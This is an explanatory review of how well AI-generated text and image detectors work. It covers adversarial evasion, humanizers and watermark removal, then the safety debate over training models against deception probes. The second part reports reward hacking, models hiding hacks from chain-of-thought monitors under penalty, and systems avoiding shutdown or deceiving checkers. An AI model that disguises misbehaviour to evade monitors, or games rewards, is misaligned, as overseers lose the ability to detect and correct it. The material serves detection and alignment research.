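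Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text. They recommend choosing a tolerable false-positive rate first and comparing detectors at that rate. With a limit of 0.5%, they found that only Pangram still detected machine text accurately. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors. Two flagged none of 495 human passages and the third flagged 4%, while each missed at most 1% of passages that models wrote from a simple prompt. When the models imitated a particular author, the detectors missed 10% to 18%.

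The false-positive rate also depends on whose writing the detector checks. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set an open version of Pangram to flag 1% of human benchmark text. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages archived from the web before 2022, nearly all of which people wrote. The errors clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 pre-2022 pages.

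### Generators the detector never saw

Ding, Wang and colleagues collected images from 26 generators released or updated in 2025 and 2026 and tested 15 published detectors on them. Most had an accuracy near 50%, and three detected at most 0.2% of the generated images. Retraining one of those three, AIDE, on 5% of the collection raised its accuracy on the rest from 49.7% to 87.1%, and MAFDNet reached 88.5%. On DailyBench, another recent collection, the retrained AIDE's accuracy was 52.3% and MAFDNet's was 69.8%, so much of what the detectors learned was specific to the first collection. The researchers also re-encoded every image as a JPEG, so compression may account for some of the published detectors' failures.

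Newer image generators are not always harder to detect. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that the detector B-Free was 98.9% accurate on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its accuracy was 60.2% on GPT-Image-1.5, 72.1% on the later GPT-Image-2, and 92.9% on Nano Banana Pro.

Nakajima and Mizuno give the clearest measurement for text because they varied only the model that wrote it. They had 23 language-model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT, then trained detectors with thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate. A detector trained on the same version it was tested on typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. Detectors trained only on the same vendor's earlier versions caught more than 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 new versions, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. These two versions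 also differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors.

Detectors trained on newer models also miss text from older ones. Those trained on the three latest OpenAI versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, so an institution that replaces its old training data may stop catching text from old models.

### Compression, editing and circulation

Ordinary processing can erase the traces a detector relies on or create false ones. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) notes that GenImage, a standard benchmark, has a compression bias, and corrects it by compressing the generated images too. Without this correction, a detector can do well by recognizing compression instead of signs that an image was generated.

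In *REALIS* (2026), image distortions lowered the average AUROC of off-the-shelf detectors from 0.72 to 0.54, close to guessing, and that of detectors fine-tuned on the dataset from 0.87 to 0.65. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) reports notable drops for 17 detectors after images were shared on social media or re-digitized. Some of this loss is avoidable. In *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, Konstantinidou, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2025) improved several detectors' AUROC on social-media images by an average of 26.87% through better design choices.

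The hardest recent test uses images that circulated in connection with public events. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, gathered 600 generated or edited images and 638 photographs of similar subjects, with people checking the evidence for each label. All ten specialized visual detectors did worse than their own averages on eight other benchmarks, five of which also aim at realistic conditions. Half of them appear here:

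| Detector | Balanced accuracy, eight other benchmarks | Balanced accuracy, WildAIGC-Bench | AI images caught | Photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | 95.0% | 60.6% | 22.8% | 1.7% |
| OmniAID | 90.9% | 62.5% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| B-Free | 86.9% | 66.6% | 36.3% | 3.1% |
| DDA | 85.1% | 64.6% | 37.7% | 8.5% |
| PGC | 76.2% | 50.5% | 15.5% | 14.6% |

A badly chosen threshold cannot explain the whole drop, because AUROC also fell for all ten. Small edits are one reason detection is difficult. For 17 of 20 edited photographs, most of the 24 systems tested accepted both the original and the edit.

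General-purpose models that read images did better (Gemini-3.8-Flash reached 79.2%), partly because they use other evidence. One identified a picture of the Hollywood sign burning as fake using the fact that the sign had survived the fire. Cropping out captions and watermarks lowered these models' average recall by 12.8 points but raised the visual detectors' average recall by 5 points.

Text detectors can also flag writing that a person wrote and a model only polished. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% of abstracts from 2013 to 2015 after a model lightly edited them, and its competitor GPTZero flagged 38%. Whether those flags are errors depends on whether the journal permits such editing.

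### Outputs altered to escape detection

Carlini and Farid showed in 2020 that tiny changes to images could cut a detector's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.0005 with full access to the detector, and to 0.22 without it. In *RAID* (2025), Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues tested seven detectors, most of them newer. With gradient access, they reduced every detector's AUROC to 0.05 or less by optimizing changes to both real photographs and generated images. An AUROC near zero means that the detector almost always rated the real photographs as more likely to be synthetic than the generated images.

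When they optimized images against six detectors and tested them on the seventh, its AUROC fell by 65% to 87% on average, depending on the size of the change. As a control for ordinary image damage, they also tested random noise of the same maximum size, which lowered AUROC by only 10% to 16%.

For text, Nicks and colleagues showed in 2024 that a detector's score can serve as the reward for training a language model to write undetectable text. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) repeated this kind of training against Fast-DetectGPT. The trained model also evaded Binoculars, which measures something similar, but not StyleDetect, which compares writing style. Unlike the other two detectors, StyleDetect had 100 examples of the original model's writing for comparison. But a detector that used the same examples to compare meaning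 did much worse, so style features account for much of StyleDetect's success.

Most people who want to evade a text detector use a humanizer, a commercial tool that rewrites machine text to sound human. Some humanizers are ordinary language models instructed to write conversationally, so they may not be optimized against any detector. The table compares their effects with those of deliberate optimization. For images, it gives results at the middle of Eddoubi and colleagues' three size limits, for two detectors that were not used in the optimization.

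| Alteration | Detector | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images optimized against seven other detectors (Eddoubi and colleagues) | DDA | AUROC | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| | AIDE | AUROC | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Language model trained against Fast-DetectGPT (Rivera Soto and colleagues) | Fast-DetectGPT | AUROC | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| | Binoculars | AUROC | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| | StyleDetect | AUROC | 0.97 | 0.96 |
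| Humanized student essays (Masrour and colleagues) | GPTZero | Recall at 5% false positives | 99.7% | 60.0% |
| | Binoculars | Recall at 5% false positives | 94.2% | 28.2% |
| | DAMAGE | Recall at 5% false positives | 100% | 98.3% |
| Humanized abstracts (*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*) | Pangram | Recall | 80.6% | 1.5% |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile, since Pangram's makers built DAMAGE to withstand humanizers. The two studies used different kinds of text and may have used different tools and detector versions, and Masrour and colleagues were testing their own product. They also trained a rewriting model on outputs that had evaded DAMAGE, and DAMAGE still detected 93.2% of that model's texts at the default threshold. However, a single round of training on existing examples puts much less pressure on a detector than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning.

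Rivera Soto and colleagues trained a rewriting model both to imitate particular human authors and to avoid detection. On single documents, it evaded every detector they tested, including style-based ones. Detection recovered as the number of documents from the same source grew.

### What evasion does to quality

Eddoubi and colleagues do not call their changes imperceptible, and they report no test on human viewers. On SSIM, a similarity measure where 1 means identical, the altered images averaged 0.85 at the smallest limit on the size of the changes and 0.63 at the middle one. DDA's AUROC still fell to 0.52 at the smallest limit, so evasion did not require the more damaging changes.

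For text, Masrour and colleagues asked GPT-4o which version of a passage was more fluent. It chose output from the best group of humanizers in 26% of comparisons, from the worst group in under 3%, and from the model trained against DAMAGE in 14%.

Fluent rewriting can still change the facts. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) checked whether numbers, names and quoted phrases survived rewriting by 11 commercial humanizers. Each tool altered or dropped at least one of these in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the quoted phrases were only sample wording, but 10 of the 11 tools altered a number or name in at least 20% of the relevant documents. These percentages come from about 20 documents per tool, and AI systems, not people, validated the checking program.

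Tools that evaded detectors better were not clearly less accurate. The rank correlation between evasion and the share of details preserved was −0.46, but its confidence interval included zero. Even the tool that evaded detectors least altered details in 55% of documents. Readers therefore cannot infer from a wrong number in a humanized text that optimization against a detector caused the error.

### Published detectors as training targets

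An optimizer can use a detector's score for any image or text as its objective. Anyone can compute gradients of that score if the detector's weights are public, but access to a scoring service is enough to select outputs that pass or to train a generator by reinforcement to produce more of them. The detector's published accuracy does not cover outputs optimized in these ways.

Restricting access to a detector denies attackers its gradient and can limit their queries, but attacks often transfer from public detectors. Eddoubi and colleagues found that changes optimized on one CLIP-based detector transferred well to others of that kind but barely affected two convolutional ones. Optimizing against several kinds at once largely removed that protection. In one example, noise computed on a public detector changed a commercial service's verdict on a fake news picture from 70% fake to 91% real. Secrecy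 also makes evaluation harder because, as Epoch AI points out, makers can update detectors without notice. Nakajima and Mizuno tested a version of Pangram's detector that the company retired within weeks of their last queries.

Unlike an adaptive critic, a detector in use can be updated only after someone collects new examples. Retraining then involves a trade-off between false positives and missed rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors side by side, one per model version, and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, compared with about 21% if the detectors' errors had been independent. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, although its training data included some. Training against a simulated opponent does not guarantee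 protection either. Wang and colleagues found that RADAR, a detector trained in competition with a paraphraser, had an AUROC of only 0.65 on humanized text.

A watermark is a signal that the generator adds on purpose, for example by slightly favouring certain words, so that a detector need not search for accidental traces. It helps only if the generator's maker takes part and the signal remains detectable. Masrour and colleagues tested SynthID, Google's text watermark, at a 5% false-positive rate. They detected it in 87.6% of watermarked texts before a paraphrasing model rewrote them and in 5.4% afterwards, about the same rate as for text with no watermark. The paraphraser had not been optimized against SynthID.

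### What observation can and cannot show

Tests on circulating material show how well detectors work in practice, but only on items whose origin is known. Yu and colleagues included an image only if a disclosure, an original photograph or an investigation documented how it was made. Their collection therefore omits fakes that nobody has exposed, which may be harder to detect.

Screening records also don't show how many items are machine-written, because the share flagged depends on both the detector's recall (the share of machine-written items it catches) and how many human items it flags by mistake. Suppose a journal flags 10% of its submissions with a 1% false-positive rate. About 10% of submissions are machine-written if the detector's recall is 90%, but about 31% are if its recall is 30%. Text from before 2022 can be used to measure the false-positive rate, and Visokay and colleagues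 did this when estimating that 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. No comparable sample exists for measuring recall on current web pages, so they relied on labelled benchmarks. Removing a benchmark that overlapped with the open detector's training data lowered the detector's estimated recall on fully generated English text from 90% to 73%.

An editor also cannot tell from low recall alone why a detector is missing text. In this experiment, Pangram missed 6.5% of the abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those rewritten by Muse-Glimmer, although the prompts were the same and only the model changed. It wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts. An editor who saw such a jump in missed abstracts might wrongly suspect that authors had begun using humanizers.

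## The dispute over learned detectors as training targets

People who run text through a humanizer usually want to escape detection, but a model trained against a detector can learn to evade it without intending to. This is because training reinforces whatever scores well, including behaviour that the detector misses. AI safety researchers disagree about whether developers should take this risk. The dispute is mostly about probes meant to detect deception, cheating or harmful intent in a language model's activations.

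### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states the objection in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons he expects advanced AI to be lethal. He argues that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect, so the training also works against interpretability.

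Yudkowsky does not estimate how much training against a detector removes bad thoughts and how much it makes them undetectable. A developer may not be able to tell either, because both effects lower the detector's score. He also thinks that testing behaviour cannot distinguish them, since a system that understands its situation can choose its outputs to deceive the people checking it.

Supporters of training on probes agree with Yudkowsky that rewarding good outputs does not control the process that produces them. He writes that nobody has a general method for putting a particular inner property into a system. Supporters think rewards based on internal features are the most promising way to do so.

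### Why supporters expect an accurate probe to help

Reinforcement learning selects among things a model already does. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at a task and cheats in half of them, and an accurate probe flags nearly all the cheating. Almost every unflagged attempt is then honest, so training mostly reinforces honesty.

The same supporters expect training to fail if the optimizer differentiates through the probe. Cheating may depend on many parts of the network, while a linear probe measures one direction at one layer. If so, shifting the activations slightly is easier than removing the cheating. This fits the experiment in which Llama 3's activations crossed a fixed probe's boundary while much of the harmful behaviour remained.

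Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula that separates the two effects. Let $s_t(y)$ be the probe's score for text $y$ at training step $t$, and let $\omega_t(y)$ be the factor by which the next update changes that text's probability. Because $\omega_t$ averages 1 over the model's current texts, the average score changes by

$$\Delta T_t = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t, s_t) + \mathbb{E}\big[\omega_t\,(s_{t+1}-s_t)\big].$$

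This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The covariance, called selection, measures how much the update favours high-scoring texts. The remaining term, called transmission, measures how the scores of the same texts change because the network reading them has changed, so it is zero when that network is frozen.

When the probe reads the model being trained but no gradient passes through the probe, training can favour one text over another but not one internal representation of the same text. This is because all the samples in a round normally come from the same weights and differ only in their text. This limit supports the distinction between scoring samples with the probe and differentiating through it, but selection can still favour texts that mislead the probe.

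### How far a small miss rate can grow

Suppose half of a model's 20,000 samples misbehave, and the probe flags 99% of the bad samples and none of the good ones. Then 10,000 good samples and 100 bad ones pass, and training only on those cuts misbehaviour from 50% to about 1%. If the bad samples that pass then get the same reward as the good ones, further training doesn't reinforce one kind over the other, and the rate stays at about 1%.

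The outcome changes if misbehaviour also helps with the task. Suppose programs that cheat always pass their tests, while honest programs pass about 61% of the time. Keeping only the programs that pass multiplies the odds of cheating by 1/0.61, or about $e^{0.5}$. After $n$ such rounds the odds are

$$\frac{1}{100}\,e^{0.5n},$$

which reach 1 to 1 when $n = 2\ln 100 \approx 9.2$. The table gives the share of passing samples that misbehave.

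| Rounds | Probe misses 1% | Probe misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 10.9% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 59.7% | 12.9% |
| 15 | 94.8% | 64.4% |
| 20 | 99.5% | 95.7% |

A probe that misses a tenth as often delays parity by fewer than five rounds, where a round is the amount of training that multiplies the odds by 1.65, which could be many steps. Reducing the advantage of cheating delays parity more. If honest programs passed 95% of the time, cheating would gain only about 5% per round, and parity would take about 90 rounds.

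The calculation assumes that the probe always misses a certain kind of misbehaviour, which the model can learn to produce. If every bad sample instead had an independent 1% chance of escaping detection, the odds would shrink about 60-fold per round despite the bonus.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse chance errors of this sort. Let $J$ be the probability that a grader rewards a good solution minus the probability that it rewards a bad one. They study GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. In their model, the share $p$ of bad solutions changes at the rate

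$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, bad solutions die out and errors only slow the process. If $J$ is negative, they take over. Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python code while corrupting its rewards at set rates, and accuracy on held-out problems rose or fell with the sign of $J$.

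This is good theoretical support for an accurate probe, but $J$ is an average over all bad solutions. In the odds example, $J$ is 0.99 overall but 0 for the kind of misbehaviour that the probe always misses. The probe does nothing to discourage that kind, so even a small task bonus decides the outcome. Rad and colleagues themselves warn that labels from AI systems can have systematic biases as well as random errors.

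A task bonus can also arise unintentionally. Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic questions with four answer options, rewarding only correctness. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When the suggestions were right 25% or 10% of the time, wrong ones had almost no effect. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so following it earns no extra reward.

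In Rad and colleagues' model, training cannot produce an answer that had zero probability originally, which suggests that a disguise must exist before training can reinforce it. But real networks generalize between prompts, as Black and colleagues' image generator did with the dolphin riding a bike.

### When disguise costs less than change

Another position holds that neither side is right in every case, because the result depends on whether the model can hide a feature more easily than it can change the behaviour, and on how much reward the behaviour earns. A probe makes a better training target when it reads information the model needs for its work, since hiding that information would damage the work, and when the behaviour is an incidental bad habit that the model can drop with little loss of reward. But a system might avoid being shut down because doing so helps with almost any goal.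 It would lose a lot by giving up that strategy, so a linear probe that detects it would make a poor training target. On this view, developers should be able to explain before training why the feature will be harder to change than the behaviour.

Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment, in which no reward depended on a probe, indicates that some changes to a feature are very easy to make. The original probe classifies any statement with a positive score as "derivable". In the ten dishonest models, it gave underivable statements average scores between +2 and +13, and derivable ones between +22 and +27. Erasing the remaining difference may be much harder than raising the underivable statements' scores above zero.

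Prasad and colleagues rely on a frozen reader and checks for natural text to make evading the probe harder than learning the behaviour. Their results are consistent with this. The student's word probabilities differed from the original model's by 10% to 20% more on false claims than on supported ones, as expected from a targeted change, though the figures varied considerably between runs.

They also suggest sending cases to a more resource-intensive verifier when a probe is uncertain. That would correct borderline mistakes, but the danger in the odds example comes from samples the probe passes, possibly with great confidence. Catching those requires checking some confident passes as well.

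Soubki and colleagues kept the reader fixed without using a second copy of the model. They trained only the layers after layer 12 and read features at layer 12, so a given text always produced the same activations there. Selection alone then predicted how the features' average strength changed from one saved version to the next, with a correlation of 0.98. They doubt that freezing so much of the network would be practical in ordinary training.

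### Keeping a measure out of the reward

Some developers train against one detector and keep another for monitoring. In *Beam Model Technical Report*, the Reflection Team (2026) used a language-model judge to look for reward hacking in programming solutions that had passed their automatic tests. The team gave the judge only the final code change. If the judge flagged a solution, the model being trained received no more reward than it would for a failed attempt of the same length. The team also monitored that model's written reasoning for signs that it intended to cheat, but did not use the results in the reward.

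The team updated the judge's instructions during training as the model discovered new hacks. In the odds example, this removes repeatable misses before a task bonus can multiply them very far. Updating the instructions can also indirectly connect the monitor to the reward. If developers find new hacks by reading the model's reasoning, they will penalize the hacks it mentions sooner than those it leaves out. This pressure is much weaker than a penalty on every sample, but it still favours reasoning that doesn't mention hacks.

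In a small Google training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduce the company's safety work on Gemini 4 Argon in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the run's results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without direct pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

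If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 at the end. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46. The 61% fall in terminology would greatly overstate the fall in openly discussed hacks, perhaps because the model still mentioned most of them but more briefly.

Written reasoning is easier to disguise than an internal feature. The model can leave out a sentence and still submit the same code, and 11.2% of the hacks already went unmentioned in the reasoning when the run began, so training had plenty of such examples to reinforce. To hide an internal feature from a probe on the live model, the network has to represent or compute something differently, which may damage the hack if the hack depends on that feature.

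The weakness that Google found remains when the reader is frozen. If it scored the student's reasoning, leaving out the incriminating sentence could still improve the score, as it did under Google's penalty. Prasad and colleagues avoided this because their reward probes scored the correction or retraction itself, which is the behaviour they wanted to improve.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that, under light optimization, adding a monitor of written reasoning to the reward produced more capable and more aligned agents. The same monitor could detect cheating in programming tasks far more effectively than one that saw only actions and outputs, so losing it would make cheating harder to detect.

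### How each side can answer

Yudkowsky's best answer to the supporters is that a probe's initial accuracy applies to the model before training. Once training has removed the misbehaviour that the probe detects, the probe misses most of what remains. In the odds example, the probe that started with a 1% miss rate catches none of the remaining bad samples. A system that looked for ways around the probe would also disguise its misbehaviour much more often than chance. Supporters concede that their argument may fail against a system far more intelligent than people, but they expect today's models to find evasion difficult.

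Supporters can answer that even in the odds example, training first reduces misbehaviour from 50% to 1%, and misbehaviour later grows only if there are both repeatable misses and a task bonus. A developer can stop training before that growth matters. Supporters can add that using a probe only for monitoring also selects for models the probe misses. Suppose that, without a probe in training, 58% of models are aligned, 40% are misaligned and flagged, and 2% are misaligned and missed. A developer who discards every flagged model and tries again will end up with a misaligned model 2/60, or 3.3%, of the time. Training against the probe would be safer if it produced undetected misaligned models less often than that.

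Developers who keep a separate monitor can argue against Yudkowsky that optimizing against one detector need not make all of them unreliable. With image generators, held-out networks revealed errors even while the distances used for training kept improving. Those who agree with Yudkowsky can reply that a monitor may share the training detector's errors, and that a deceptive system could evade both with the same behaviour.

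### The empirical claims in dispute

The two sides disagree about how samples that pass a probe late in training will behave. Supporters expect the vast majority to still be well behaved. A resource-intensive verifier could test this by checking a random selection at intervals. If 1% of the passing samples were bad, checking 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one bad case, provided the verifier can recognize it.

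They also disagree about whether missed misbehaviour gets more reward than good behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and is meant to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. A developer could measure the extra reward for missed misbehaviour early in a run and estimate how soon such misbehaviour would become common, although the extra reward may change as the model learns.

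It is harder to measure whether a model can disguise a behaviour more easily than change it. Prasad and colleagues' result comes from a 12-billion-parameter student trained for 360 steps. A more capable model might hide features more easily, or it might depend on them more. Testing this would require increasing the optimization pressure until either the behaviour improves or the probe fails, and comparing the result with similar training that does not use the probe.

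The case for separate monitors depends on how often they miss the same samples as the detector used in the reward. If a monitor misses 10% of bad samples and its errors are independent of the detector's, it will catch 90% of those the detector misses. If it misses the same kinds of misbehaviour as the detector, it may catch almost none of them. Developers need to measure this overlap on samples produced after optimization, because the two may fail independently on ordinary text and still miss the same samples after training.
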